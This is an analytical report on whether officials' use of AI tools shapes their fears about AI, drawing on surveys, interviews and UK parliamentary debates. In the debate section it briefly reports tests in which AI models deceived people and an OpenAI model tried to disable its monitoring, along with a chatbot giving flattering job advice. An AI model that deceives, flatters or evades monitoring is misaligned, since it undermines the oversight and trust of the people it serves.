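The intervals treat each survey as a simple random sample in which everyone answered, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even so, neither overall change is likely to be due to chance. Republicans went from mostly not supporting regulation to supporting it by about two to one. Democrats were more supportive in both years. Support rose by more among Republicans than overall, so it must have risen by less than 18 points among everyone else, unless the mix of parties changed between the surveys.

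A little over half of the officials (52% in the paper's summary and 54% in its results) also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

Officials' expectations about specific effects did not change significantly. They expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and to help with innovation and infrastructure. It is a little strange that they became much gloomier about AI overall without becoming clearly gloomier about any specific effect. They may have begun to fear something that was not on the survey's list, such as loss of human control, which was getting a lot of attention by mid-2023. Or their general attitude may have soured.

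The questions can't settle this, because none of the sets Hatz and colleagues describe covers an AI catastrophe. The closest are about great-power war and AI's overall effect up to 2100. A great-power war would be a catastrophe but might not involve loss of control over AI, and an official could expect AI's overall effect to be negative because of unemployment or surveillance.

### Why personal use cannot explain the rise

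The release of ChatGPT may well have caused much of the change in these officials' views, but that doesn't mean that using it did. A mayor who had never opened ChatGPT could have become worried after reading about it in the newspaper and arguing about it at a school board meeting. None of the study's question sets covers officials' own use of AI, so Hatz and colleagues cannot compare the mayors who had tried it with those who had not.

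The surveys also used a separate sample each time, so they cannot show that any particular official changed their mind. If worried officials were more likely to answer a survey about AI in 2023 than in 2022, that would explain some of the rise.

Personal use is unlikely to explain the whole change, as a rough calculation shows. In 2022, 65% of officials did not expect a negative long-run impact. Even if those who later tried ChatGPT had started with the same views as everyone else, and trying it had made all of them pessimists, 31% of all officials would have had to try it to raise pessimism by 20 points (0.20 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.31). The same calculation for the 18-point rise in support for regulation gives 41% (0.18 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.41).

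In 2023, only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT, though the share may have been higher among local officials. Trying ChatGPT would not have made every user a pessimist. If it had made pessimists of one in five users who weren't already pessimists, a more realistic rate, it could not have produced a 20-point rise even if every local official had tried it.

The change is also in the opposite direction from the best experimental evidence. If using ChatGPT had lowered local officials' worry by 10 points, as it did in the UK trial, and 18% of them had used it, overall worry among officials would have fallen by about 2 points. The rise that Hatz and colleagues found is ten times as large and would have hidden that fall.

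Pew's surveys show that the public became more worried over the same period, so the simplest explanation is that local officials and the public were reacting to the same news.

Hatz and colleagues show that officials' views can shift a great deal in a year, including among Republicans, who were the less supportive party. They do not appear to have published a later wave. Officials have since become much heavier users of AI, and no comparable series shows whether they became more or less worried as their use grew.

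### Party and the use of AI

Republicans in Washington use AI more than Democrats do. In the Penta survey, 69% of Republican policymakers use it daily, compared with 57% of Democrats. Among Democrats, 13% don't use it in their daily work at all, compared with 5% of Republicans. Republicans are also somewhat more likely to find AI helpful in shaping their perspectives (30% compared with 23%). Avoq found that they are more willing to rely on it for research and summarizing documents.

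Worry may be part of the reason. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Democratic campaign operatives have been much slower to adopt AI, and that many are wary about privacy and their own jobs. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Gemini for some tasks. Campaign workers are not officials, but if Democratic aides feel the same way, their worry is keeping them from using AI, rather than their use of AI changing how much they worry.

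Instructions from superiors may also matter. The Trump administration has been pushing the use of AI throughout the government, according to The Washington Post. Its political appointees are presumably mostly Republicans, so if Penta surveyed many of them, part of the apparent difference between parties is really a difference between the executive branch and Congress.

Party affiliation would confound a simple comparison of AI users and non-users because Republicans and Democrats also disagree about AI policy. In a survey of Capitol Hill staff reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, 71% of Democratic aides and 55% of Republican aides said the member they work for thinks it is important for Congress to prioritize legislation on AI's potential risks. The survey slides are undated, and aides were describing their bosses' views rather than their own, but the figures are good enough to illustrate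 the disagreement.

Suppose there are 1,000 officials from each party who use AI at the rates Penta found and hold the views reported in the Canvass survey, and that using AI does not influence those views.

| Party | Daily users | Daily users who think legislation is important | Others | Others who think legislation is important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Democrats | 570 | 405 (71%) | 430 | 305 (71%) |
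| 1,000 Republicans | 690 | 379 (55%) | 310 | 171 (55%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,260 | 784 (62%) | 740 | 476 (64%) |

In this example, using AI has no effect on how much people care about the risks, but a researcher who ignored party would find that daily users care slightly less than the others, by 2 points. This false gap would be about 4 points if the researcher compared everyone who uses AI with those who avoid it entirely, because a larger share of the people who avoid AI are Democrats.

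So party is worth adjusting for but is unlikely to produce a large gap by itself. It would matter more on questions that divide the parties more sharply. In the Ohio poll, 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans wanted AI regulated at the federal level, a difference that would by itself create a gap of about 6 points between daily users and others. A 20-point gap among federal officials would give researchers more reason to suspect a real effect of use, though they would also have to check seniority, age and occupation.

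Party differences can also hide a small effect of AI use. If using AI raised concern by 2 points in both parties in the example, users and non-users would show the same overall level of concern. Researchers should therefore compare users with non-users within each party. This would also show whether use moves the parties in opposite directions, as information about nanotechnology did for people with different values.

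According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic aides in the Capitol Pulse survey favored a combination of federal and state AI regulation. Party would therefore create almost no false gap between regular AI users and other aides on that question. Since the survey covered both use and regulation, its organizers could check whether regular users answer differently. But the question is about which governments should regulate AI, so someone who fears extinction could choose any of the answers.

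### Legislators in Britain and Europe

British and other European sources do not fill the gap. YouGov surveyed 108 members of the UK Parliament in May 2023 for Appraise, a network concerned with AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Thom Carter of the news site DIGIT reports that just 6% believed existing regulators had the skills to regulate it. The survey covered MPs' concerns about jobs, fairness and the speed of development, and about uses such as disinformation and financial scoring, but the published list of topics does not include MPs' own use of AI or catastrophic risk.

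A British team that included Edinburgh Napier University later measured AI use without a survey. The researchers ran detection software on 4,200 motions and similar texts submitted in the UK Parliament since 2022 and flagged 243 as containing AI-assisted writing. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that the flagged share rose from 3.5% to 15% over the period, and that none of the MPs involved had disclosed using AI. In Sweden, nearly 10% of motions in the 2025–26 session appeared to involve AI, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency*.

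ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, so if the earliest texts are from before then, some of the 3.5% are probably false positives. The software also misses every other use of AI, such as research or summarizing, and can't show whether the MP or an aide wrote the text. But motions are public and carry their sponsors' names, so, unlike with anonymous surveys, a researcher could match an office's apparent use of AI with what that MP has said about its dangers.

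About 2,100 people in the European Parliament, roughly 20% of staff, use AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. This is a third of the rate Penta found in Washington, but Penta surveyed policymakers and senior staff, while the Brussels figure seems to cover the whole institution. Some MEPs are worried about colleagues using AI to draft amendments. They complain about invented laws and poor-quality text, and question whether elected representatives should hand over this part of their job.

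COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* has a chapter on how parliaments in the European Union use AI tools. COSAC is a conference of those parliaments' committees on EU affairs. The parliaments answered its questionnaire as institutions, so the chapter doesn't show what individual legislators do or think. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) studied what members of the European Parliament think, but used transcripts of committee hearings and focused on bias and discrimination.

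### What the surveys measure

The table lists what each source measures. "None reported" means that the published results contain no such question, though the full questionnaire might.

| Source | Officials' own use | Belief about advanced-AI risk | Closest question to that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penta Group | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Avoq | Yes, but may include non-officials | None reported | None reported |
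| Capitol Pulse | Yes | None reported | Who should regulate AI |
| Ohio poll | Yes | None reported | Main view of AI, such as job losses |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | Only by state | No | None |
| Hoover Institution | Yes | No | Concerns about AI at work |
| Young | Yes | No | Concerns about AI at work |
| Gallup (public employees) | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Center for Data Innovation | Yes | None reported | Enthusiasm for AI |
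| Hatz and colleagues | No | Only indirectly | AI's overall effect up to 2100 |
| Punchbowl News | None reported | No | Importance of legislation on AI's risks |
| Appraise | None reported | None reported | Optimism or pessimism about AI |
| Edinburgh Napier University | Yes, from texts | No | None |

None of these sources measures both use of AI tools and beliefs about AI risk. The surveys that ask about use are mostly about work, and their sponsors want to know about productivity, training or where policymakers get their information. Hatz and colleagues were interested in governance, and they surveyed local officials in 2022, when hardly any would have been using chatbots.

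Penta could most easily provide the missing data, because it already has a large sample and has asked about AI in at least two years. It would need to add a question about a specific catastrophe and publish the answers by AI use and party. The Ohio poll is too small for this, since its percentages imply that only 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans answered. If 30 of those 40 were users, the difference between users and non-users would have to be about 35 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

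Young's survey suggests a better comparison than either. In it, 34% of state and local employees said that their employer requires them to use AI tools. Such a requirement includes people who wouldn't have chosen to use AI, so a researcher could survey the staff of two similar agencies before and after one of them introduced it. Agencies that require AI may still differ from those that don't, and some people will resent the requirement, which could make them more hostile to AI. But if the staff who had to start using AI then changed their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, and the other agency's staff did not, that would be much stronger evidence than existing surveys of officials provide.

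## What officials say in interviews about their own use

None of those surveys covers both an official's use of AI and their fears about it, but journalists' interviews sometimes do. They show that a politician can use a chatbot regularly and still expect AI to do great harm. Nobody in the interviews claims to be unworried, which is one reason we can't tell from them whether using AI tends to make officials less worried.

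### Who uses AI and who worries about it

The table sorts officials by whether they use AI and whether they worry about it. It includes only people who have spoken publicly about both, and worry here means worry about any serious harm, including harm to jobs or children.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Chris Murphy, Elizabeth Warren | Nobody |
| Rarely or never uses AI | Frank Pallone | Nobody |

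Murphy told NOTUS that he sometimes uses Claude as a thesaurus or to fix a phrase, and added, "I see the benefit as much as I'm definitely afraid." Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, looks things up in ChatGPT and has warned of AI's "extraordinary risks". Pallone, who doesn't think he has ever used AI, has been most specific about the data centers that run it. In a letter quoted in the Lewistown Sentinel (2026), he wrote that their unrestricted growth threatens people's health. He said Congress may need a moratorium if it doesn't limit their effects on power bills, the grid, air and water.

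These interviews can't show whether users worry less than non-users, because none of the officials say they are relaxed about AI. Officials who feel that way have little reason to tell a reporter while polls show voters turning against AI.

The table would be empty if it covered only risk from advanced AI. Murphy didn't explain how AI would "destroy us", Pallone's letter is about power and pollution, and Warren has mostly warned about money. Bernie Sanders has been much clearer about that risk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The table leaves him out because the only use he has described is a video in which he questioned Claude about privacy, data centers and politics, and one filmed conversation isn't everyday use. It also leaves out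 Josh Hawley, who had only just tried ChatGPT when he spoke to Business Insider.

Six other members of Congress have told reporters whether they use AI, but not how dangerous they think it is.

| Official | Own use | Closest remark to a view on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Angus King | Uses Claude "all the time" | Trusts it for data, less for analysis |
| John Hickenlooper | Uses AI "for everything" | None |
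| Don Beyer | Prefers Claude, and went back to school to study machine learning | Likes its maker's focus on safety and ethics |
| Tommy Tuberville | Talks to ChatGPT on long drives | Its answers may not be fully correct |
| Tim Kaine | "Not intentionally" | AI summaries of his email are often wrong |
| Roger Wicker | "Heavens no" | None |

Any of the six may have firm views on catastrophe that didn't come up in the interviews. Beyer's preference for Claude suggests that he cares about safety, but he could care about it without expecting a catastrophe.

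An official's support for regulation doesn't show how likely they think an AI catastrophe is either. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has used AI to analyze requests for grant funding. He and Ted Cruz also lead a bill that would let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Schatz could support that bill whether he thinks the chance of a catastrophe is zero or 50%.

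### How Warren changed her mind

Warren is the best case for comparison because she talked about chatbots both before and after she started using ChatGPT. She used to complain that they were inaccurate. The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* quotes her warning that AI could sound sensible while giving "one wrong answer after another". According to Gizmodo, she was still refusing to use chatbots in 2025 and said she might as well ask a random person on the street.

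By December 2025 she had changed her mind. She told Business Insider that she had started using ChatGPT more after seeing her daughter use it, and now found it "really valuable" for basic research, such as finding out how many people live in Mississippi and how many are over 65. She said it still made things up occasionally.

Her opinion of the tool's usefulness changed most. She also seems to have become less worried about inaccuracy, which she had once called a source of "real threats". In Business Insider's *Lawmakers are beginning to grapple with how their staff use AI*, she treats it as something her staff can handle by checking the answers. Looking up population figures could teach her more about inaccuracy than about any other danger she has mentioned.

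Warren's other fears don't appear to have faded. In an April 2026 speech, she compared AI companies' borrowing to the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks*, 2026). By June she was also warning about electricity prices, job losses and Chinese AI weapons (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). Her earlier interviews about chatbots don't cover these subjects, so it is hard to say whether she became more worried about them. But her statements suggest that ChatGPT hasn't reassured her about AI in general.

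In April, Warren said she could not tell what AI's future would hold. Her main worry was that AI companies would earn too little to repay their debts, whereas people who fear loss of control think AI may become far too capable.

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Warren backed a pause on advanced AI in September 2026, nine months after she told Business Insider about using ChatGPT. Her stated policy had become more cautious in that time, but ChatGPT probably had little to do with it. She had described using it mainly to look up facts, and Common Dreams reported that industry insiders were publicly warning that AI could wipe out humanity around the time she backed the pause. She may also have had other reasons to support a pause, such as concern about jobs.

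Gizmodo had interpreted Warren's use of ChatGPT and Murphy's use of AI as a kind of surrender, though it granted that Warren hadn't given up on regulation. Her support for a pause suggests that interpretation was wrong, at least in her case.

### Fears that came before the chatbots

Senator Chris Murphy was publicly alarmed about AI more than two and a half years before he told Business Insider that he used it. In a March 2023 post quoted by Gizmodo, he called the outsourcing of so many human functions to AI "potentially disastrous". He still worries about this, and he draws some of his evidence from being a parent. In remarks published by his office, he mentioned his two school-age children and said he had already seen kids outsource critical thinking and friendship. He probably learns little about that from using Claude as a thesaurus.

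Hawley compared AI to the atomic bomb in 2023, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. When he finally tried ChatGPT, he asked it about the Puritans in the 1630s and was pleased with the answer. In 2026 he still wanted Congress to act, telling Raw Story that "there needs to be legislation on this" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). One question is very little use, so his case is weak evidence of how a year of use would affect a policymaker's beliefs about AI risk.

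Officials have started using AI for different reasons. Warren followed her daughter's example, while Hawley felt he should see the technology he had been holding hearings on. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona told NOTUS that he downloaded Claude partly because Republicans were relying on AI and he wanted to understand what it could do. None of the three said they started because they had decided AI was safe.

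Unease seems to keep some officials away from AI tools. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon recalled exchanging about three sentences with a voice assistant, possibly Amazon's Alexa, a few years earlier, and said it "freaked me out". When NOTUS asked Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois whether he planned to use AI, he said he would be careful because he didn't completely trust it. Someone comparing users with non-users could therefore wrongly conclude that using AI had made the users less uneasy.

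### Do regulators need to be users?

Several people told Otterbein and colleagues that lawmakers should have experience with AI, though some put it much more strongly than others. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said only that "it helps to have experience using it." Rob Flaherty, a Democratic digital strategist, called understanding what AI can do "essential to figuring out what we ought to do about it." The unnamed House Democrat went furthest, saying that anyone who oversees AI has to use it regularly. Pallone, who made the comparison to heroin, and Kaine, who relies on reading and his own judgment, are on the other side.

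Which of them is right depends on what a regulator needs to know. Using a chatbot is a good way to learn about its mistakes. Representative Jared Huffman of California asked Copilot about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and argued with it because it kept replying that Kirk was still alive. But people can learn about such mistakes without regular use, as Kaine did from an email tool he didn't choose to use.

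People can also learn what AI can do by using it, if they give it hard tasks. Kelly has tried to build his own applications with Claude, and Senator Adam Schiff used AI to draft a living trust for himself and his wife. Murphy uses AI as a thesaurus, which will teach him much less about its progress, however often he does it. Regular use is therefore a poor test of whether someone knows what AI can do.

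Even heavy use doesn't show people how developers make a model. In March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy posted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry", and that nobody had programmed it to. The Daily Beast's *Senator Chris Murphy’s ChatGPT Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready* reports that AI researchers quickly told him he was wrong. He was right that nobody had programmed the chemistry in, but ChatGPT learned it because OpenAI trained it on text that included chemistry, not because it decided to. Its answers would look the same either way, so he could have used it for years without discovering his mistake.

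The same goes for most of the dangers these officials talk about. People can't learn from using a chatbot how it affects local power bills or how much money its maker has borrowed. Pallone's committee staff have been learning about data centers by talking to communities, nonprofits and AI companies. Much of the best evidence about loss of control comes from tests of models that officials can't use.

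Pallone is therefore right that a person can have good grounds for regulating AI without using it, but his comparison with heroin is weaker as an argument for not bothering to try it. Heroin's effects stay much the same from year to year, while AI's abilities can change within months, so an impression of AI goes out of date quickly. Spending an afternoon with ChatGPT is also not dangerous, unlike trying heroin.

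Kaine's approach depends on having good things to read. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years, but abolished it in the 1990s, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, doesn't use AI and told Otterbein and colleagues that she needs a "primer on AI".

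Training for congressional staff is mostly about how to use AI tools. In *Can Congress Use AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a trainer describes sessions that explain what a language model is and how to write a good prompt, and that include live demonstrations. One of the most common early uses was thinking up acronyms for bills. This is reasonable office training, but someone could do very well at it and know nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

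Banks's modest claim holds up best. Some experience helps, especially with hard tasks, but regular users can still be ignorant of most of what matters, which people can learn from others without using AI themselves.

An anonymous Republican senator told Otterbein and colleagues that low use of AI in Congress has helped cause a knee-jerk negative reaction to it among several lawmakers. No one else in these interviews comes as close to saying that using AI would make officials less worried. The senator may be right about some of these lawmakers, but was guessing at their motives, and they may also be responding to polls. Not all non-users are hostile to AI. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who doesn't use AI but may start, said only that Congress hasn't worked out how much to regulate it.

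### How far to trust the quotations

Congress has plenty of members who use AI and plenty who don't, so reporters can make it look very different depending on whom they quote. In April 2026, NOTUS interviewed over a dozen Democratic senators who were experimenting with chatbots, and described lawmakers in its headline as "learning to love AI". Five months later, Otterbein and colleagues wrote about members who don't use AI.

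Politicians also choose their words for effect. The National (2026) reports that journalists and voters used to ask American candidates the price of a gallon of milk to test whether they could relate to ordinary people, and that aides looked up prices to prepare them. "Do you use AI?" may be turning into a similar question. Politicians may say yes to seem up to date, or no to seem on the side of worried voters. Pallone's comparison with heroin came in a statement his spokesperson sent after the interview, so he had time to look for a memorable line. Murphy's "destroy us" may be partly a joke.

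Some members of Congress don't know whether they use AI. Representative Maxine Waters of California said she couldn't remember, and Senator Susan Collins of Maine said it occasionally pops up on her phone.

Staff use of AI makes it even harder to separate users from non-users. When Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida filed an amendment to this year's defense bill, its public summary included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" because an aide had pasted in the chatbot's answer unedited. According to The Washington Post, one Republican aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. A member who has never used a chatbot could therefore read out questions that one helped write. The aides know these tools better than most of their bosses do, but they talked to the Post about office rules, bills that AI had made up and clumsy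 prose, not about whether AI might be catastrophic.

### Legislators in Kansas

State legislators get less attention from the national press, so they may have less reason to say things for effect. Kansas News Service interviewed several from both parties in 2026 for *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, and they worried mostly about errors and relying on AI too much.

Sean Willcott, a Republican, told a committee that he uses AI regularly and had used it to help write his remarks about AI. He thinks it is dangerous to rely on it too heavily, because an answer can sound intelligent and still be wrong. Nick Hoheisel, also a Republican, has used chatbots since 2023 to check whether other states have laws with similar wording. They have given him false information, especially about case law, and he urges colleagues to "double and triple check their work." Rui Xu, a Democrat,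 thinks AI is an effective tool that needs watching for bias and mistakes.

Hoheisel has also supported a law against AI-made child sexual abuse material and introduced a bill to create an AI task force. Like Schatz, he uses the tools and wants rules for them, but he doesn't say in the interview what he thinks about catastrophic AI risk.

The clearest skeptic was Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who prefers to read testimony "with my own eyes" and draw her own conclusions. Better chatbots wouldn't remove her objection, because she thinks reading and judging are a legislator's job. But she has some sympathy for colleagues who use them. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February, and she thinks many members use chatbots because they can't keep up otherwise.

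None of the Kansans quoted mentioned loss of control or a mass-casualty attack. This fits the idea that seeing errors makes people worry about reliability without changing their views on advanced AI. But the Kansans were answering questions about work in the Statehouse and may not have thought to bring up anything else.

Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including research, email, speeches and writing bills. Lawmakers there have no full-time staff. Researchers who want to know how using AI affects legislators themselves might therefore learn more in states like South Dakota than in Congress, where aides do much of the work.

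## The record of legislative debates

Parliaments publish nearly everything their members say in debates, whereas journalists choose which parts of an interview to print. In four UK debates about AI between December 2025 and June 2026, 16 of 83 speakers clearly warned that AI could escape human control or kill people on a massive scale. Only three speakers mentioned using AI themselves, and one of them gave such a warning. Nobody said that using AI had made them more or less afraid of a catastrophe.

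Parallel Parliament and Westminster Brief republish the four transcripts from Hansard, Parliament's official record. One is of the House of Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The other three are from the House of Lords: a debate on the risks of AI systems on 8 January 2026 (Westminster Brief), a short session of questions to a minister on 26 January 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and a debate on what AI does to relationships and society on 5 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026).

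### What a transcript can show

A transcript shows the reasons a legislator gives in public and the people they cite, but not what the legislator privately believes. Ministers state the government's position, and a member who fears extinction may decide that talking about children's safety will win over more colleagues.

Members also run out of time. Most speakers in the Commons debate had three minutes each, and the Labour MP Sarah Russell had to stop before she got to the effects on health. A peer, almost certainly Baroness Harding, said on 8 January that there were "very real fears" that AI could get out of control, and suggested an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led into embryo research in the 1980s. Westminster Brief's transcript doesn't name the speaker, but Harding made the same suggestion on 26 January, in a question that didn't mention loss of control. Anyone who read only the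 second debate wouldn't know she had raised that fear.

Speakers are even more likely to leave out their own use of AI. Peers declare relevant financial interests before they speak, but they have no custom of saying whether they use a chatbot. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords in June that just over half of UK adults use generative AI. If the speakers in these debates used it at half that rate, about 20 of the 83 would be users, but only three said they were.

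### The counts

A reader can repeat the count with four rules:

- Include everyone who speaks on the subject, once per debate. That covers ministers and members who only interrupt, but not the chair or anyone dealing only with procedure.
- Record own use only if the speaker describes personally using or running a chatbot or similar tool. Remarks about what "we" all do don't count, and neither does a ride in a driverless car.
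- Record a clear warning if the speaker says that AI could escape human control or kill people on a massive scale, or approvingly quotes someone who does. A worry that people will hand too many decisions to machines is not enough by itself.
- Record a passing mention if the speaker raises such a danger only vaguely, as a joke or as somebody else's fear.

| Debate | Speakers | Mention own use | Clear warning | Passing mention |
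|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, AI safety, 10 December 2025 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Lords, risks of AI systems, 8 January 2026 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Lords, superintelligent AI, 26 January 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lords, relationships and society, 5 June 2026 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| All four | 83 | 3 | 16 | 22 |

Several peers spoke in more than one debate, so the total represents fewer than 83 people. Identifying passing mentions often required judgment. Lord Holmes ended his speech in June by saying that we are like flies to the bots, which "kill us because they are bored", and it is hard to know how seriously he meant it. The clear warnings are easier to identify, though another reader might classify two or three of them differently.

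One of the three people who mentioned using AI tools themselves gave a clear warning (33%), compared with 15 of the other 80 (19%). This comparison supports no conclusion, because with only three people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and the other 80 certainly include users who didn't say so.

The counts also can't show whether peers became more or less worried over time. The share giving a clear warning was 62% on 8 January and 12% in June, but the debates had different subjects. Lord Fairfax called the January debate to discuss superintelligence, which he considers the most pressing issue facing humanity, while the Archbishop of Canterbury called the June debate to discuss what AI means for human relationships.

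### The three who mentioned using AI

Lord Knight, a Labour peer, told the Lords in June that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is one of his main collaborators. It had helped him summarize what philosophers have said about relationships. In the same speech he said there was "a real risk" that developers would build superintelligent systems that act outside human control and threaten humanity's existence. Like Senator Murphy, he both uses Claude and fears AI. He didn't connect his fear to his use of Claude, and cited a call for "a brake" on AI by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

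Baroness Stuart, who had overseen civil service recruitment as First Civil Service Commissioner, described testing a chatbot by telling it that she was bad at making judgments and asking what to write in a job self-assessment. It suggested saying that she was working to refine her decision-making. When she told it that she always got things wrong, it advised her to show how she learned from mistakes. She wondered how far she would have to go before it said that she might not be right for the job, but it never did.

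She concluded that chatbots have built-in assumptions, which were easy to spot in this case but are much harder to spot in others. This insight came from using a chatbot, and it is quite useful for someone who thinks about recruitment. But it is about flattery and bad advice. She didn't say whether AI might escape human control, and her main message was that people should keep making their own decisions.

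In August 2025, the Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI replica of himself, built by a constituent's start-up, which answered questions in his voice. With loose limits on what it could say, the replica was entertaining and would write dating profiles on request, but people could also get it to say things that weren't true. Tighter limits made it safer but much less useful. Sewards read thousands of transcripts himself, found that the replica created more work than it saved, and shut it down that December.

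Sewards told the Commons that usefulness and safety would be "a balancing act", and asked for proportionate regulation and space for businesses to experiment. He could change the replica's limits and see what happened, so he learned something that an ordinary user might miss. His experience could be reassuring, since the tight limits held when somebody tried to make the replica support repressive regimes, or worrying, since a company that has to choose between a safe product and a useful one may choose the useful one. Sewards didn't apply it to catastrophe. His replica could only talk, which also made it much easier to control than an agent that can act.

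Jim Shannon, a Northern Irish MP, came closest to describing himself as a non-user. He said he was not keen to use AI and knew very little about it. He was worried about scams, jobs and children's schoolwork, but didn't mention loss of control. The few speakers who mentioned their own use therefore show no clear pattern. One user was worried about loss of control, while two other users, like Shannon, didn't raise it.

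### Where the fear of catastrophe comes from

The 16 speakers who gave clear warnings mostly relied on experts. Nine cited people who work or have worked at AI companies, eight cited AI scientists or safety researchers, and five cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned about AI systems that might evade human control. Some cited more than one of these. None cited constituents or their own use of AI.

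Lord Fairfax said that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the Commons debate, quoted the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and described tests in which models had deceived people. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, cited tests by Apollo Research in which an OpenAI model tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring it. Campaign groups had helped some of the speakers prepare, which helps explain why they cited similar sources.

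Speakers drew on personal experience much more often when they discussed everyday harms. Shannon had received convincing scam texts. Lord Kamall described being turned down for a bank account without an explanation, and asked what would happen if a hospital treated patients that way. Baroness Uddin had met a 15-year-old who said her best friend was a chatbot. These stories are about things people can see happening, and no peer or MP could tell a similar story about losing control of a superintelligent system.

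Like the Kansas legislators, speakers seem to draw on their experience with AI when they discuss everyday harms but not when they discuss catastrophe. This is weak evidence about what shaped their beliefs, because speakers want to persuade, and a Nobel Prize winner's warning sounds more authoritative than their own unnerving experience with ChatGPT. Lord Knight's use of Claude might have affected how plausible he finds superintelligence without his mentioning the effect or even being aware of it.

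Speakers' accounts of their sources are not always reliable either. In June, several peers cited remarks Clark had made that week. Baroness Owen quoted him as saying that if it were possible to slow AI down elegantly, "that would likely be a good thing", and added that he thought slowing down would be immensely difficult. Lord Shinkwin, apparently referring to the same remarks, said that Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a global freeze, and asked the government to back a halt. The transcript is good evidence that Shinkwin cited a warning from Anthropic, but it is not a reliable record of what the warning said.

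### Who chooses to speak

Most legislators don't speak in any given debate on AI, and those who do often already care about the subject. Only 20 of the 650 members of the Commons, not counting the chair, took part in the debate on AI safety. The debate doesn't show that one MP in ten worries about losing control of AI. Nor does it show that the share is lower, since some worried members may have had other commitments.

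Debate records can also show a false link between using AI and worrying about it, because some members are more likely to speak than others. Suppose a legislature has 2,000 members. Half use AI, and 10% of both users and non-users are worried about an AI catastrophe. One in five worried members speaks in a debate. Among members who aren't worried, one in 20 users speaks, because they find AI interesting, but only one in 100 non-users does. As a result, 31% of the users who speak are worried, compared with 69% of the non-users who speak.

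| Group | Members | Worried members | Worried speakers | Other speakers | Worried share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Non-users | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 54 | 43% |

In this example, AI use is unrelated to worry in the legislature as a whole, but among those who speak, users are far less worried than non-users. This is called collider bias, and it arises because non-users who aren't worried have little reason to speak. So even if every speaker in the four debates had said whether they use AI, a difference in worry between users and non-users might only reflect who chose to speak.

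The debates have one advantage over the press interviews, in that some of the speakers are openly relaxed about AI. Lord Johnson of Lainston said in June that AI was "the most amazing thing ever to happen to us" and that he couldn't understand why those around him looked so gloomy. He thought the emergency was helping people cope when machines do most of the work, not controlling AI. On 8 January, another peer doubted that language models would ever lead to human-level intelligence.

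Neither said whether they use AI. Johnson declared that he has invested in AI companies and hopes to join the board of one. These interests could be a cause or a result of his optimism.

### Counting words by computer

Computers can analyze far more debates than a person can read. Researchers in Helsinki have used them to study parliamentary talk about AI, and others have used them to study the Canadian Hansard. Neither project links what members say to whether they use AI themselves, nor does Chiappetta's study of European Parliament hearings. No published study of speeches in the US Congress appears to make that link either.

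Word counts can mislead. In the June debate, seven peers used the word "existential", but only one of them, Lord Knight, was among the five who gave a clear warning. Baroness Gill used it about threats to religious traditions, and Lord Raval about Britain's need for its own AI industry. Lord Watson cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction without using the word. Similarly, Lord Magan used "catastrophic" about what will happen when the AI investment bubble bursts.

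More sophisticated software could deal with some of this by analyzing the surrounding sentences. It could also search years of debates for first-person mentions of ChatGPT or Claude, which would produce more than three cases. But it would miss members who use these tools and never say so, who are probably the large majority of users.

### Speeches that AI helped write

Sean Willcott, the Kansas legislator who used AI to help write his remarks about AI, was open about it, and Lord Knight was also open about his use of AI. Such openness seems rare, since a team at Edinburgh Napier University detected undisclosed AI writing in MPs' motions. Lord Cashman told the Lords in June that some of its members propose amendments on the advice of AI, but he didn't name them.

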